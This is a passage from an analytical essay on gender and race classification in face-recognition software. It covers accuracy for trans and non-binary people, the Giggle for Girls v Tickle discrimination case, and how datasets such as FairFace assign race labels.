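The services in the table labeled 29.5% of trans men female and 12.7% of trans women male. Software that detected sex assigned at birth would label trans men female and trans women male, but both rates are below the 50% expected from random guessing. The results therefore contradict the College Fix headline *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, if "sex" means sex assigned at birth.

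But sex also covers bodily traits that can change. Testosterone makes facial hair grow, for instance, and a classifier that responded to such traits could produce figures like these if most of the trans people in the sample had taken hormones. Scheuerman and colleagues did not record who had. They do describe a bearded trans man, holding a syringe, who wrote that he was back on testosterone. Microsoft's software labelled him female. One photograph doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a beard was not always enough for the software to label someone male.

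The idea that the software measures gender identity fits the results no better. A measure of identity would be equally accurate for #man and #transman, since people in both groups say they are men. The software predicts identity accurately when people look the way most people of their gender look, and much less accurately when they don't, which is when a company would need a measure of identity rather than appearance.

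Gender expression explains some of the examples. All the services with a classifier returned "female" for a non-binary person in heavy eyeliner, who had written that wearing make-up was distressing because people associate it with women. Several of the companies also sell image labelling, a separate feature that lists whatever it finds in a picture. Microsoft's version labelled a trans man in eyeliner and red lipstick "woman", but it labelled a trans woman in fuchsia lipstick "boy". The study did not compare photographs of the same people with and without make-up, which would be a proper test.

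Perceived gender is the remaining candidate for what the software measures, and the likeliest, because many training labels come from annotators who judge by appearance. Confirming this would require showing the same photographs to strangers. Suppose the software disagrees with strangers about trans men only 2.4% of the time, which was its error rate for the #man group. By the formula given earlier for annotators' errors, its 29.5% error rate for trans men would then imply that strangers would take between 27% and 32% of them for women. If strangers misjudged only 10% of them, the software would be doing badly even as a measure of perceived gender.

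Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that trans men fared worse than trans women because the training photographs of men were less varied. Judging by the table, a general lean towards answering "female" may be another partial cause. Amazon's software leaned that way, since it was right about women more often than men, and it had the widest gap between trans women and trans men (29 points). IBM and Microsoft leaned the same way less strongly and had smaller gaps. Clarifai leaned towards "male" and had almost no gap. Four services are too few to prove anything, but a company could get more trans men right and more trans women wrong by changing the constant in the scoring formula, without making the software any better at telling men from women.

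### The defence from appearance

Amazon anticipates much of this criticism in its documentation. It warns customers not to read its labels as gender identity and advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. In 2019, Clarifai called its attribute "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine" instead of "male" or "female".

Estimating how people appear is a legitimate aim. According to AWS, customers usually use facial attributes to help search a catalogue of photographs, and a picture editor looking for "a woman at a desk" wants someone readers will see as a woman. The software can serve that purpose even if it gets some people's gender identity wrong. But a company that defends its product this way should not present its accuracy figures as measures of how well it identifies sex or gender identity.

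The critics reply that customers take the output to be the person's gender, and the format encourages them to. The sample response on AWS's *detect-faces* page has a field named "Gender" with the value "Male" and a confidence of 99.57%. The same page warns that an emotion label describes only how a face looks, since someone with a sad face may not be sad. It has no such warning for gender, which AWS discusses on a different page.

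Gender classifiers have been used to set prices and control access, not only to search photographs. For International Women's Day in 2019, ticket machines in Berlin scanned passengers' faces and gave women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. Setting a fare this way means treating the label as a fact about the passenger, regardless of what the software's manual recommends. Giggle for Girls, a women-only app, required a face check to join.

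Keyes found researchers proposing further uses, such as billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women, and cameras that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. The Instagram results give a rough idea of how such a camera would perform. If 1,000 men used a men's bathroom and ten of them were trans, a camera with Amazon's error rates would raise the alarm for about four of the ten trans men and 45 of the other 990. Each trans man would be about eight times as likely as another man to set it off, but about nine in ten alarms would be for cisgender men. Keyes is more worried about what happens after an alarm, because people already call the police on trans people for using a bathroom.

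Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom designed technology, about automated gender recognition. The interviewees worried about their safety and freedom, and about the emotional effect of software repeatedly getting their gender wrong. Some also thought that a correct label could be affirming for trans men and women. The systems they discussed were hypothetical, so the interviews help explain why a mistake might hurt, but not how often it would. In a real case from the Instagram captions, a trans woman complained that she had spent an hour getting ready and a shop had still addressed her as "sir". The Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai classifiers all misclassified her too.

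### Remedies

Including more trans people in the training data might well improve accuracy for trans men and women, and Keyes acknowledges that some researchers have built classifiers this way. It would not help non-binary people as long as the classifier has only two labels.

A third label would make a correct answer possible for non-binary people, but the software would still have to learn it from faces. That would work only if non-binary people looked more like one another than like men or women, and there is little reason to think they do. Amazon's records of celebrities do have more than two gender categories, which AWS lists as male, female, nonbinary and unlisted. But there the software only has to recognise the celebrity and look up their "known gender identity" rather than guess it from the face. Scheuerman and colleagues also warn that any classifier able to pick out trans people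 could help a hostile government find them or an employer avoid hiring them.

In the dispute over Rekognition, Amazon and ITIF stressed confidence scores as the remedy. A threshold would discard close calls, such as Clarifai's scores of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male for a young woman standing beside a statue. But Clarifai also labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket male with a score of 0.951, which only a strict threshold would catch. Scheuerman and colleagues did not report how many of the errors about trans people had high scores, so their results don't show how much a threshold would help. Three of the eight services with a gender classifier that they reviewed, including Microsoft's, gave no score.

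For non-binary people, a threshold can at best prevent a wrong answer, and getting no answer can also put them at a disadvantage. A passenger whom the Berlin ticket machine could not classify would presumably have paid the full fare, unless the operator provided another way to claim the discount.

Asking people their gender avoids most of these difficulties. A ticket machine that scanned faces for gender could have had a button instead. Some passengers would lie, but a man could probably fool a face scan by wearing a wig. Keyes favours asking on principle, arguing that people know their own gender, so no system that assigns it without their consent can be inclusive of trans people. This argument is strong against a machine that acts on its label as the person's gender, but weaker against a researcher who estimates only how strangers see someone, because the researcher doesn't assign that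 person a gender.

Nobody can ask the people in an archive of old photographs, or everyone who walks past a billboard, what their gender is. In these cases Keyes recommends checking whether the customer needs to know gender. An advertiser who wants to reach people interested in cars can look for that interest directly. Scheuerman and colleagues similarly suggest labelling visible features such as beards and make-up. A cosmetics company could then look for people who wear make-up, including men, without guessing anyone's gender. These labels are still sometimes wrong, but a person can usually check them against the photograph.

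### Which companies still sell it

The simplest remedy is to remove the label. By 2019, the face services of large American companies such as Amazon and IBM left out race, and in February 2020 Google removed gender labels from its Cloud Vision API. Google had no gender classifier for faces, so the change affected its image labelling, which began to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the labels conflicted with the company's principle against unfair bias (*Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API to avoid bias*). Google emailed developers using the service, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020).

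Google's stated reason is too strong if "inferred" means guessed with better than even odds, given that four other companies' software was right about 98% of the people tagged #man or #woman. It is correct if it means that appearance cannot establish a particular person's gender. (VentureBeat's report also gave the error rate for trans men as 38%, which was Amazon's rate and not the average.)

Two years later, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft gave a different reason, arguing that general access to such predictions invites misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services.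 It did not claim that the predictions were impossible, and it cited the lack of an agreed definition only for emotions. It kept the capabilities for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind users.

Microsoft's list of retired labels includes beards and make-up, the kind of label that Scheuerman and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for gender. If Microsoft had retired only gender, customers could easily have got around the policy by treating "beard" as "man" and "lipstick" as "woman". Retiring the beard and make-up labels also took them away from customers who had harmless uses for them.

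By the time of the audit by Owens and colleagues, IBM had also dropped its gender labels, while Face++ and Kairos still sold theirs. Whether those two still did in late 2026 is less certain. In September 2026, more than six years after Google dropped its labels, Amazon still listed gender among the attributes that its paid Rekognition service returns for a face.

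## Giggle for Girls: a women-only app that checked members' faces

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social media app for women, used a gender classifier to decide who could join. Amazon advises its own customers against using gender classifiers this way. In February 2021 the software let in Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman. About seven months later the app's founder, Sall Grover, looked at the same photograph, saw a man and blocked her. Tickle sued, and the litigation lasted until September 2026.

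### How the check worked

Grover had the idea for Giggle after therapy for sexual abuse. According to her evidence in the Federal Court of Australia's 2024 trial judgment, she wanted to give women an online refuge from men, where they could find roommates and work, get advice and, in one part of the app, date other women. Her father found Kairos's classifier, which Grover told the court she saw as "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day in perceiving sex". She took "gender" in Kairos's "gender detection" to mean biological sex.

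A test version of the app came out in February 2020, before the software was in place. It soon received more than 5,000 applications from people Grover judged from their selfies to be men. After Giggle added the software, new users gave a phone number and took a selfie. Users whose faces the software labelled female got in at once, and the others saw a message inviting them to try again.

Kairos's software purportedly got 94% of faces right. Grover said she had chosen this level, below the maximum, so that the software would turn away fewer women over poor photographs. A customer can't normally choose a classifier's accuracy, so she had probably adjusted a confidence threshold. A more lenient threshold turns away fewer women but admits more men.

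Grover, her mother and a friend therefore looked through the selfies of people the software had accepted, and blocked anyone who looked male to them. Grover gave evidence that between 50 and 5,000 people a day tried to join. Suppose 4,800 men and 200 women applied in one day, and the software classified 94% of each group correctly. It would have admitted 288 men and 188 women. A reviewer who classified 98% of each remaining group correctly would then have blocked all but about six of the men, but would also have blocked about four of the women.

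The second look would have been very effective against men, but it could not help the 12 women the software had rejected, because the reviewers routinely saw only the faces it had accepted. A rejected woman had to try another selfie or write to Giggle. In her written evidence, Grover said that she looked up the photographs of people who wrote in and admitted those who looked female. Under cross-examination, she said that the emails to one Giggle address were mostly abuse from men, and that staff deleted or ignored them, sometimes by the hundreds or thousands. Human review at Giggle mostly meant that women the software had accepted could still be rejected, although people often recommend such review to protect those whom software gets wrong.

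### One photograph, three judgements

Tickle had lived as a woman since about June 2017. She had taken hormones, had surgery in 2019, and in September 2020 received a new Queensland birth certificate that recorded her sex as female. The software accepted her selfie in February 2021. Justice Bromwich, the trial judge, thought it most likely that Giggle had a backlog and that Grover did not look at the photograph until about September. Grover could not remember blocking Tickle, but said it would have been "the same as removing all males".

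In October Tickle emailed to ask for help and signed the message "Roxy". Grover apologised, asked for a phone number and promised to look into the problem personally. Later that month, after Tickle had called and texted her, Grover looked up the selfie, told her father that a man had called, and blocked the number.

Grover's assessment matched the sex Tickle was assigned at birth, while the software's matched her birth certificate and gender identity. A selfie shows none of these, so both assessments were right, by some definition, about something neither Grover nor the software had observed. The software's answer may also have been a close call, since Grover had set it to favour admission and the court's judgment gives no score for Tickle's face.

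Grover gave the same answer the second time she looked. That is some evidence of reliability but not of validity, because she was judging the same picture with the same idea of what a man looks like.

### From indirect to direct discrimination

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act forbids service providers to discriminate on several grounds, including gender identity. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that seems neutral but disadvantages one group, and it is lawful if the condition is reasonable.

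In August 2024 Bromwich found that Giggle had discriminated indirectly, by requiring users to look like cisgender women, and awarded Tickle A$10,000. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination, reasoning that Grover most likely hadn't known Tickle was transgender and so could not have acted because of her gender identity.

Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, three judges, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026), replaced his finding with a finding of two acts of direct discrimination, removing Tickle from the app and refusing to readmit her. They doubled the damages to A$20,000. This included aggravated damages for Grover's treatment of Tickle during the case and in public comments, according to *Giggle v Tickle* (2026), a summary by Equality Australia, an LGBTIQ+ organisation that took part in the appeal.

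Giggle argued that Grover had removed Tickle for looking like a man, and that this had nothing to do with gender identity. The judges pointed to the Act's definition of gender identity, which covers a person's "gender-related identity, appearance or mannerisms". The Act also forbids acting on a characteristic that people with a given gender identity generally have, or that others generally attribute to them. Abraham and Kennett looked at the selfie themselves and wrote that Tickle's hair and clothing presented her as a woman, but that she had, "for want of a better expression, male facial features". Transgender women often have such features, or are assumed to, so blocking Tickle because of them was discrimination on the ground of gender identity.

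The judges also generalised about faces, but they relied on a weaker claim than Grover did. They needed only to show that people associate such features with transgender women, while Grover needed the features to establish a particular person's sex.

Perry pointed out that the Act does not expressly require a discriminator to know the other person's gender identity. If it did, a shop could refuse to serve a transgender woman because her voice sounded too masculine, and she would have no claim unless the shop knew she was transgender, which nobody should have to disclose to gain protection. A knowledge requirement would also help people who, like Grover, deny that transgender women are a category separate from men, because they could always say they had seen only a man.

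### Compared with whom?

Direct discrimination also requires that Giggle treated Tickle worse than it would have treated someone with a different gender identity in the same circumstances. Giggle proposed comparing Tickle with a cisgender man, whom it would also have blocked, so Tickle would have suffered no worse treatment. The judges instead compared Tickle with a cisgender woman, whom Giggle would have let in.

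Perry argued that comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the treatment that Parliament had meant to prevent. She also relied on a Queensland case about a woman with a severe hearing impairment, who complained that police had treated her worse because she could not communicate by ordinary speech. A tribunal had compared her with a hearing person who also had difficulty communicating. The appeal court called this a mistake because the comparison would make it impossible to prove discrimination based on that difficulty.

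Abraham and Kennett thought the comparison also required them to decide whether Tickle was a woman. If she was a man, Giggle might have treated her differently from a cisgender woman because of her sex rather than her gender identity. They did not accept that her birth certificate settled the question, because a state document cannot control the meaning of a federal law. They relied instead on ordinary Australian usage. In a 1993 pension case, judges of the same court had said that "woman" includes a transgender woman who has had surgery, and Abraham and Kennett thought this usage had become more common since.

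Much of the disagreement about the case is about this step. Grover holds that sex at birth is the only valid basis for calling anyone a woman, and Bromwich accepted that she genuinely believes this. On that view, the comparison with a cisgender woman fails, and a court would have to treat the case as one about sex, where Giggle had a better defence.

### Special measures

That defence was the Act's exception for "special measures", which allows otherwise discriminatory steps towards substantive equality between men and women. Bromwich thought it might well have succeeded if a cisgender man had sued. Giggle argued that it also covered excluding transgender women, because the Act provides that a special measure is not discrimination under any of the listed sections, including the one on gender identity.

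Abraham and Kennett conceded that this is the more natural reading of the clause on its own. They rejected it because it would allow a women-only swimming class for adults, for example, to exclude lesbians and still count as a measure for equality between men and women. In their view, a measure that promotes one kind of equality is a defence only against a claim of the same kind.

The swimming example is persuasive about lesbians, because excluding them does nothing for equality between women and men. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks, as Grover does, that a service must exclude transgender women to be for women at all. But the judges also argued, independently of the example, that the Act has protected several groups since 2013 and does not rank women's equality with men above the rest. They acknowledged that this may limit the pursuit of some understandings of women's rights,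 and said it was not for the court to decide whether that is good.

Neil Foster, a law academic quoted in the Anglican Church League's *Giggle v Tickle, the Federal Court Appeal* (2026), called the decision legally wrong and said it pointed to the need to amend the Act. The Coalition of Activist Lesbians' *Giggle v Tickle (Appeal)* blames the Act's definition of gender identity, which it considers circular and based on stereotypes. The complaint about stereotypes has some merit, since the Act refers to characteristics that people "generally" impute to a group, but the Act does so to forbid acting on them.

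The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal by Giggle in September 2026, according to The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case*. The ruling remains in force, but the refusal is not an endorsement of its reasoning. "I will never stop fighting," Grover said, according to Human Events' *Giggle for Girls denied appeal with Australian High Court* (2026).

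### What the court left open

The ruling contains no general rule about software that checks faces. Kairos's software had admitted Tickle, so the judges didn't have to decide whether a rejection by software would have been unlawful. Abraham and Kennett described the requirement to look like a cisgender woman as "a decision-making tool" for excluding people Grover did not regard as women, and they based their finding of direct discrimination on that use of it.

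Another service might welcome transgender women, use face software only to keep out men, and reject some transgender women by mistake. A court might treat these rejections as direct discrimination, since the software would still be responding to facial features. The court might also treat them as indirect discrimination, and the service could then argue that the check was reasonable. Giggle made that argument too late for the judges to consider it.

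No one argued that one of the Act's general exemptions applied, either. These cover services that by their nature only one sex can use, and some competitive sport. The Australian Human Rights Commission can also grant exemptions on request. It refused one to the Lesbian Action Group, which wanted to hold events without men or transgender women, but a single Federal Court judge ruled for the group in April 2026 after it challenged the refusal. Perry and colleagues also left undecided whether a transgender woman who has not had surgery is a woman under the Act, and whether Giggle was a special measure.

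### What an appearance test does under each definition of "woman"

Suppose a service admits everyone whose appearance its checker classifies as female and refuses everyone else. Whether each decision is right depends on how the service defines "woman". The table lists some cases where definitions conflict or the check fails.

| Applicant | Decision | If "woman" means female at birth | If it means legally female | If it means identifying as a woman |
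|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender woman who looks male | Refuse | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Transgender woman, female birth certificate, looks male | Refuse | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Transgender woman, female birth certificate, looks female | Admit | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Transgender woman, male birth certificate, looks male | Refuse | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Transgender man, male birth certificate, looks male | Refuse | Wrong | Right | Right |
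| Non-binary person, female birth certificate, looks female | Admit | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Cisgender man who looks female | Admit | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The check would sometimes be wrong under every definition in the table. It would always be right only if "woman" meant a person who looks female to the checker, and Giggle's two checkers, the software and the review, disagreed about Tickle. The check did not fit even Grover's own definition. Giggle's lawyers told the appeal court that the app was open to transgender men, but a transgender man with a beard would probably have failed both the software and the review.

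British equality law now uses the definition in the table's third column. In *For Women Scotland* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 means a biological woman, and that a certificate recognising a transgender woman as legally female does not change this. Perry cited the case only on the point that people may alter their appearance with surgery and hormones. A women-only service in Britain that meets the Act's conditions can therefore exclude transgender women. If it used faces to decide whom to exclude, it would still admit transgender women who look female and turn away some people who were female at birth.

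Most of the women such a check wrongly refuses may well be cisgender, because there are so many more of them. If one woman in 200 is transgender, a group of 10,000 women includes 50 transgender women and 9,950 cisgender women. A reviewer who mistakes 2% of the cisgender women for men would refuse 199 of them, about four times the number of transgender women in the whole group. These mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since Kairos's software misclassified about one Black woman in eleven in the audit by Owens and colleagues. Giggle's lawyers said that many users who did not fit stereotypes of femaleness had stayed on the app, but did not say how many it had removed.

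It is unclear whether a cisgender woman refused for looking male could win a case like Tickle's. It would help her that the Act's definition of gender identity includes appearance, whatever a person's sex at birth. But Abraham and Kennett relied on features that people associate with transgender women and not with cisgender women, so their reasoning might not extend to a cisgender woman who has those features.

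A service could reduce these mistakes by letting people it refuses offer evidence other than their face. A birth certificate would help most cisgender women, but asking for one only from women who look masculine may itself be unlawful in Australia. The Act forbids requests for information that would enable unlawful discrimination. Perry quoted the government's example of an employer who asks a woman with a masculine-sounding voice, and no other applicant, for her medical history to avoid hiring a transgender person. That employer breaks the law by asking, whether or not the woman is transgender.

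## Race labels in face datasets

Nearly all gender classifiers use the same two labels, but anyone who builds a race classifier must first decide how many racial categories to use. Researchers label faces by race, often to check whether other software works equally well for everyone. FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs, is widely used for such checks. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) say they built it because earlier collections consisted mostly of white faces.

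### How a face gets its label

Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories and adapted them to photographs. They counted Latino, which many people treat as an ethnicity, as a race because they thought it could be judged from a face. They separated Middle Eastern people from White people and split Asians into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, because these groups "look clearly distinct". They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few of them. That left seven categories, and a person of mixed race has to be put in one of them.

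Most of the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo had 7,125 random faces labelled, used the results to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures, and adjusted how many they collected from each. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped collecting pictures from the United States and Europe.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, supplied the labels. Three workers judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the ground truth. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face. If the new workers did not agree either, the researchers discarded it.

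This rule can turn a divided opinion into a definite label. Suppose half of all workers would call a certain face Latino, 30% would call it White and 20% Middle Eastern. The chance that at least two of three workers say Latino is

0.5³ + 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.50

The same calculation gives 22% for White and 10% for Middle Eastern, and all three workers differ in the other 18% of cases. If the second round follows the same rule, the face has a 59% chance of entering the dataset as Latino, a 25% chance as White and a 12% chance as Middle Eastern. The researchers would discard it only 3% of the time.

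Kärkkäinen and Joo still considered these labels noisy, so they trained a model on them, ran it on the whole dataset, and checked by hand every face where the model's label differed from the workers'. This check improves reliability more than validity. It is good for finding slips, such as a worker clicking the wrong box, but much less likely to find a mistake that most workers share, because the model learns that mistake too and gives the same label.

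The finished model was tested on photographs from tweets, news sites and protests, which Mechanical Turk workers had also labelled. The table gives the percentage of faces on which the model agreed with the workers, averaged over the three sources.

| Workers' race label | Agreement on race | Agreement on gender |
|---|---|---|
| White | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Black | 81.5 | 94.7 |
| East Asian | 76.4 | 90.3 |
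| Middle Eastern | 74.2 | 98.5 |
| Indian | 61.1 | 96.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6 | 91.3 |
| Latino | 24.7 | 97.1 |

The model's race labels matched the workers' for only a quarter of the people the workers called Latino, but its gender labels matched for 97% of them. "Latino" is probably hard to judge from a face alone, although Kärkkäinen and Joo assumed otherwise when they chose the category. Poor photographs are an unlikely explanation, since they would have made gender hard to judge too, and so is a shortage of Latino faces in training, since FairFace has similar numbers for each race.

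Later researchers have used FairFace's labels as the correct answers when testing other systems. *FineFACE* (2024) used them to compare a gender classifier's accuracy across races, and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) used them to score AI models that answer questions about pictures. If such a model's answer differs from FairFace's label, it is scored as an error.

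### What other databases explain

Kärkkäinen and Joo at least describe where their labels came from, which is unusual. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases mentioned in research on face software between 2014 and 2019. Thirty-three labelled every picture by gender, and 15 of those also labelled every picture by race. Another 25 gave only overall figures, such as the percentage of women, and 34 gave no information about race or gender.

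Of the 15 databases with race labels, three gave a source for their definition of race and described how they assigned the labels. Three more described the labelling but gave no source, and nine did neither. Gender labels were documented less often. Of the 33 databases that had them, two gave both a source and a description, two gave only a description, and 29 gave neither. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that database creators often documented lighting and camera angles at length.

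The lists of races also varied widely. One database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". A Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs was presented as covering all the world's major races with "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", terms from the era of scientific racism. The creators of MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, found 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. They settled some cases by taking the race given for at least half of the person's pictures, and others by looking at the pictures until the team broadly agreed. They labelled the remaining people, some of them of mixed race, "Other".

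Missing documentation does not make a label wrong, but it leaves users unable to tell whose judgement the label records.

### Comparing the datasets with one another

If "Black" or "White" means the same thing in two datasets, a classifier trained on one should do well on the other. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with FairFace and three other datasets made for research on fairness, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, under slightly different names. Khan and Fu trained the same kind of neural network on 80% of each dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other datasets. The table gives the percentage of faces on which each classifier matched the labels.

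| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| FairFace | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| LAOFIW | 83.0 | 64.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RFW | 89.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 93.0 |

Guessing among four equally common categories would match 25% of the labels, so the datasets clearly have a lot in common. But the predictions of the classifier trained on BFW differed from FairFace's labels for more than a third of the faces. BFW's 20,000 pictures show only 800 people, so that classifier was trained on a narrow range of faces.

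Khan and Fu also measured how far the four classifiers agreed with one another, whatever the official label. A raw percentage would be misleading here, because classifiers that mostly answer "White" would often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over the faces, and C is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose four classifiers judge four faces:

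| Face | Answers | Pairs that agree, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| A | Black, Black, Black, Black | 6 |
| B | White, White, White, White | 6 |
| C | White, White, White, South Asian | 3 |
| D | White, White, South Asian, South Asian | 2 |

P is 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Of the 16 answers, 9 are White, 4 Black and 3 South Asian, so two answers drawn at random would match with a probability of

C = (9/16)² + (4/16)² + (3/16)² = 0.41

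and κ is (0.71 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.5.

On average over the four datasets, κ was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. These figures are hard to reconcile with the usual formula. If nearly every answer about a group of faces is "Black", then C is close to 1 and κ is near zero, however well the classifiers agree. Khan and Fu probably fixed C in advance at one in four, because there are four categories. If so, two classifiers agreed about roughly 84% of the faces labelled Black and 71% of those labelled White. The ranking of the categories is the same either way.

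Khan and Fu also found that the disagreements were not random. In the two datasets that contain many pictures of each person, the classifiers agreed about some people in nearly every picture and repeatedly disagreed about others.

Khan and Fu conclude that each dataset has its own rules for assigning race. Their main evidence comes from splitting each dataset into three parts and training a classifier on each part. Except for those trained on LAOFIW, the three classifiers from one dataset agreed with one another more than the four trained on different datasets did, even though each was trained on far fewer faces. But the average differences were small, with κ rising from 0.73 to 0.75 for the faces in RFW and from 0.71 to 0.78 for those in LAOFIW. Classifiers trained on one dataset also share annotators and learn from similar photographs of similar people, and would probably agree more for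 that reason alone. The experiment is compatible with different rules but doesn't show that the rules differ much.

### When agreement reflects a stereotype

The classifiers agreed most about who is Black, and Khan and Fu suspected this was because the datasets contained only a narrow range of Black faces. To test this, they collected 27 to 49 pictures from each of eight ethnic groups, two groups per racial category, and measured how much the classifiers agreed about each group.

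| Region | Higher agreement (κ) | Lower agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

Khan and Fu suggest that the African result comes from collecting too many pictures in the United States, where most people of African descent have ancestors from West or Central Africa. A classifier trained on such pictures learns from many faces like the Gambians' and few like the Ethiopians'. FairFace offers some support for this explanation. Its creators eventually stopped collecting American pictures, and it had the lowest agreement about Black faces of the four datasets (0.67).

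The agreement score for a category therefore depends on who is in the test set. The figures in the table would imply a κ of about 0.86 if nine in ten of the Black faces were Gambian and the rest Ethiopian, but about 0.74 if there were equal numbers of each. The dataset with the narrower selection of Black faces gets the higher score. A dataset can also have equal numbers of Black, White and Asian faces and still leave out entire ethnic groups.

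The samples are small, and two groups per region cannot represent a continent. A more charitable explanation is that Balochistan lies between the Middle East and the rest of South Asia, and any set of categories produces disagreement near its borders. This explains the Balochi results better than the Filipino ones, since FairFace's own scheme classes Filipinos as Southeast Asian, and it doesn't make the labels more reliable for border cases.

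### The dilemma of bias audits

Despite these problems, auditors need race labels to check whether software fails more often for Black people. The Florida risk score mentioned earlier did not use race, and journalists could show its racial disparities only because the county's records included race. American lenders' records often do not, so researchers looking for discrimination in lending estimate borrowers' race. European law bans some uses of software to infer race from faces but makes an exception for labelling datasets.

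Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that a system that ignores race will learn and repeat the inequalities in its data, but one that uses racial categories treats them as natural properties of people, which helps to preserve a racial ranking that is unfair in itself. At a minimum, they want every race label to come with a record of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

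They also propose a way to look for unfairness without racial categories, based on segregation. The usual measure of segregation between two groups is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighbourhood i, and W and B are the citywide totals. If 80% of white residents and 20% of Black residents live in one neighbourhood, and everyone else lives in the other, D is 0.6. The calculation requires a race label for every resident.

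Benthall and Haynes would instead record features connected with race, such as skin colour, social class and national origin, and let an algorithm find the combination that differs most between neighbourhoods. Suppose 90% of the people in neighbourhood A have dark skin and 20% have a degree, while in neighbourhood B the figures are 10% and 60%. In both, 10% were born abroad. Neighbourhood A's share is 80 points higher for dark skin, 40 points lower for degrees and the same for foreign birth, so the algorithm weights the three features in the proportions 0.8, −0.4 and 0. A dark-skinned person scores 0.8 without a degree and 0.4 with one. A light-skinned person scores 0 without a degree and −0.4 with one. A cut-off at 0.2 then divides the town by skin colour, even though the algorithm was given no racial categories. The designers of another system, such as one that scores loan applications,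 could check that it treats the two groups alike.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested this. They acknowledge that the resulting groups might not match any recognised race. In a town where rich and poor people live apart, for example, the algorithm might group people by wealth. They see this as a possible advantage, because it could reveal discrimination that nobody had named. But someone still has to record each person's skin colour or other physical features, perhaps from a photograph, so part of the labelling problem remains.

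Hanna and colleagues share the concern about racial categories but reject replacing them with groups based on where people live. Employers and police officers treat people according to the existing categories, so a measure that replaces those categories can miss the effects of that treatment. Groups based on where people live may also be of little use for studying courts or workplaces. Users will probably read the new groups as races, just as customers of genetic ancestry tests read their results as race despite scientists' warnings. The objection about context is especially strong for face software, because whether a camera detects someone's face has little to do with how segregated that person's town is.

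Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers keep race but choose the dimension of it that suits their question, and collect several measures where possible. They cite a study that compared five ways of recording race in America and found that each led to a different account of inequality. They also recommend that researchers ask whether they need race labels at all. Some problems can be seen without sorting a system's predictions by race. In nine of 13 places covered by one review, for example, police forces had fed crime-prediction software with data from periods when they were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

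This advice makes sense for someone designing a new study. It is less useful to an auditor who has only FairFace, which records only the race that strangers perceived. A company with several measures of race could also report whichever one makes its product look best, unless it has to publish the results for all of them.

### Skin tone instead of race

Hanna and colleagues welcome the move in face software from race to visible features, which *Gender Shades* began by rating skin on the Fitzpatrick scale. The sociologist Ellis Monk's scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten shades instead of Fitzpatrick's six and was meant to represent darker skin better. A finer scale can separate people whom a coarse one groups together, but two raters are less likely to choose the same shade on it.

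Software can also calculate skin colour from a photograph. A common measure, which Kärkkäinen and Joo used, is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b)

L is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b is the amount of yellow. Higher angles mean lighter skin. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45 degrees, but so does skin with L = 70 and b = 20, which is both lighter and yellower. Sony researchers therefore proposed in 2023 reporting two numbers, one for lightness and one for hue, which runs from red to yellow. An audit can then check whether software fails for people whose skin is equally light but differs in hue.

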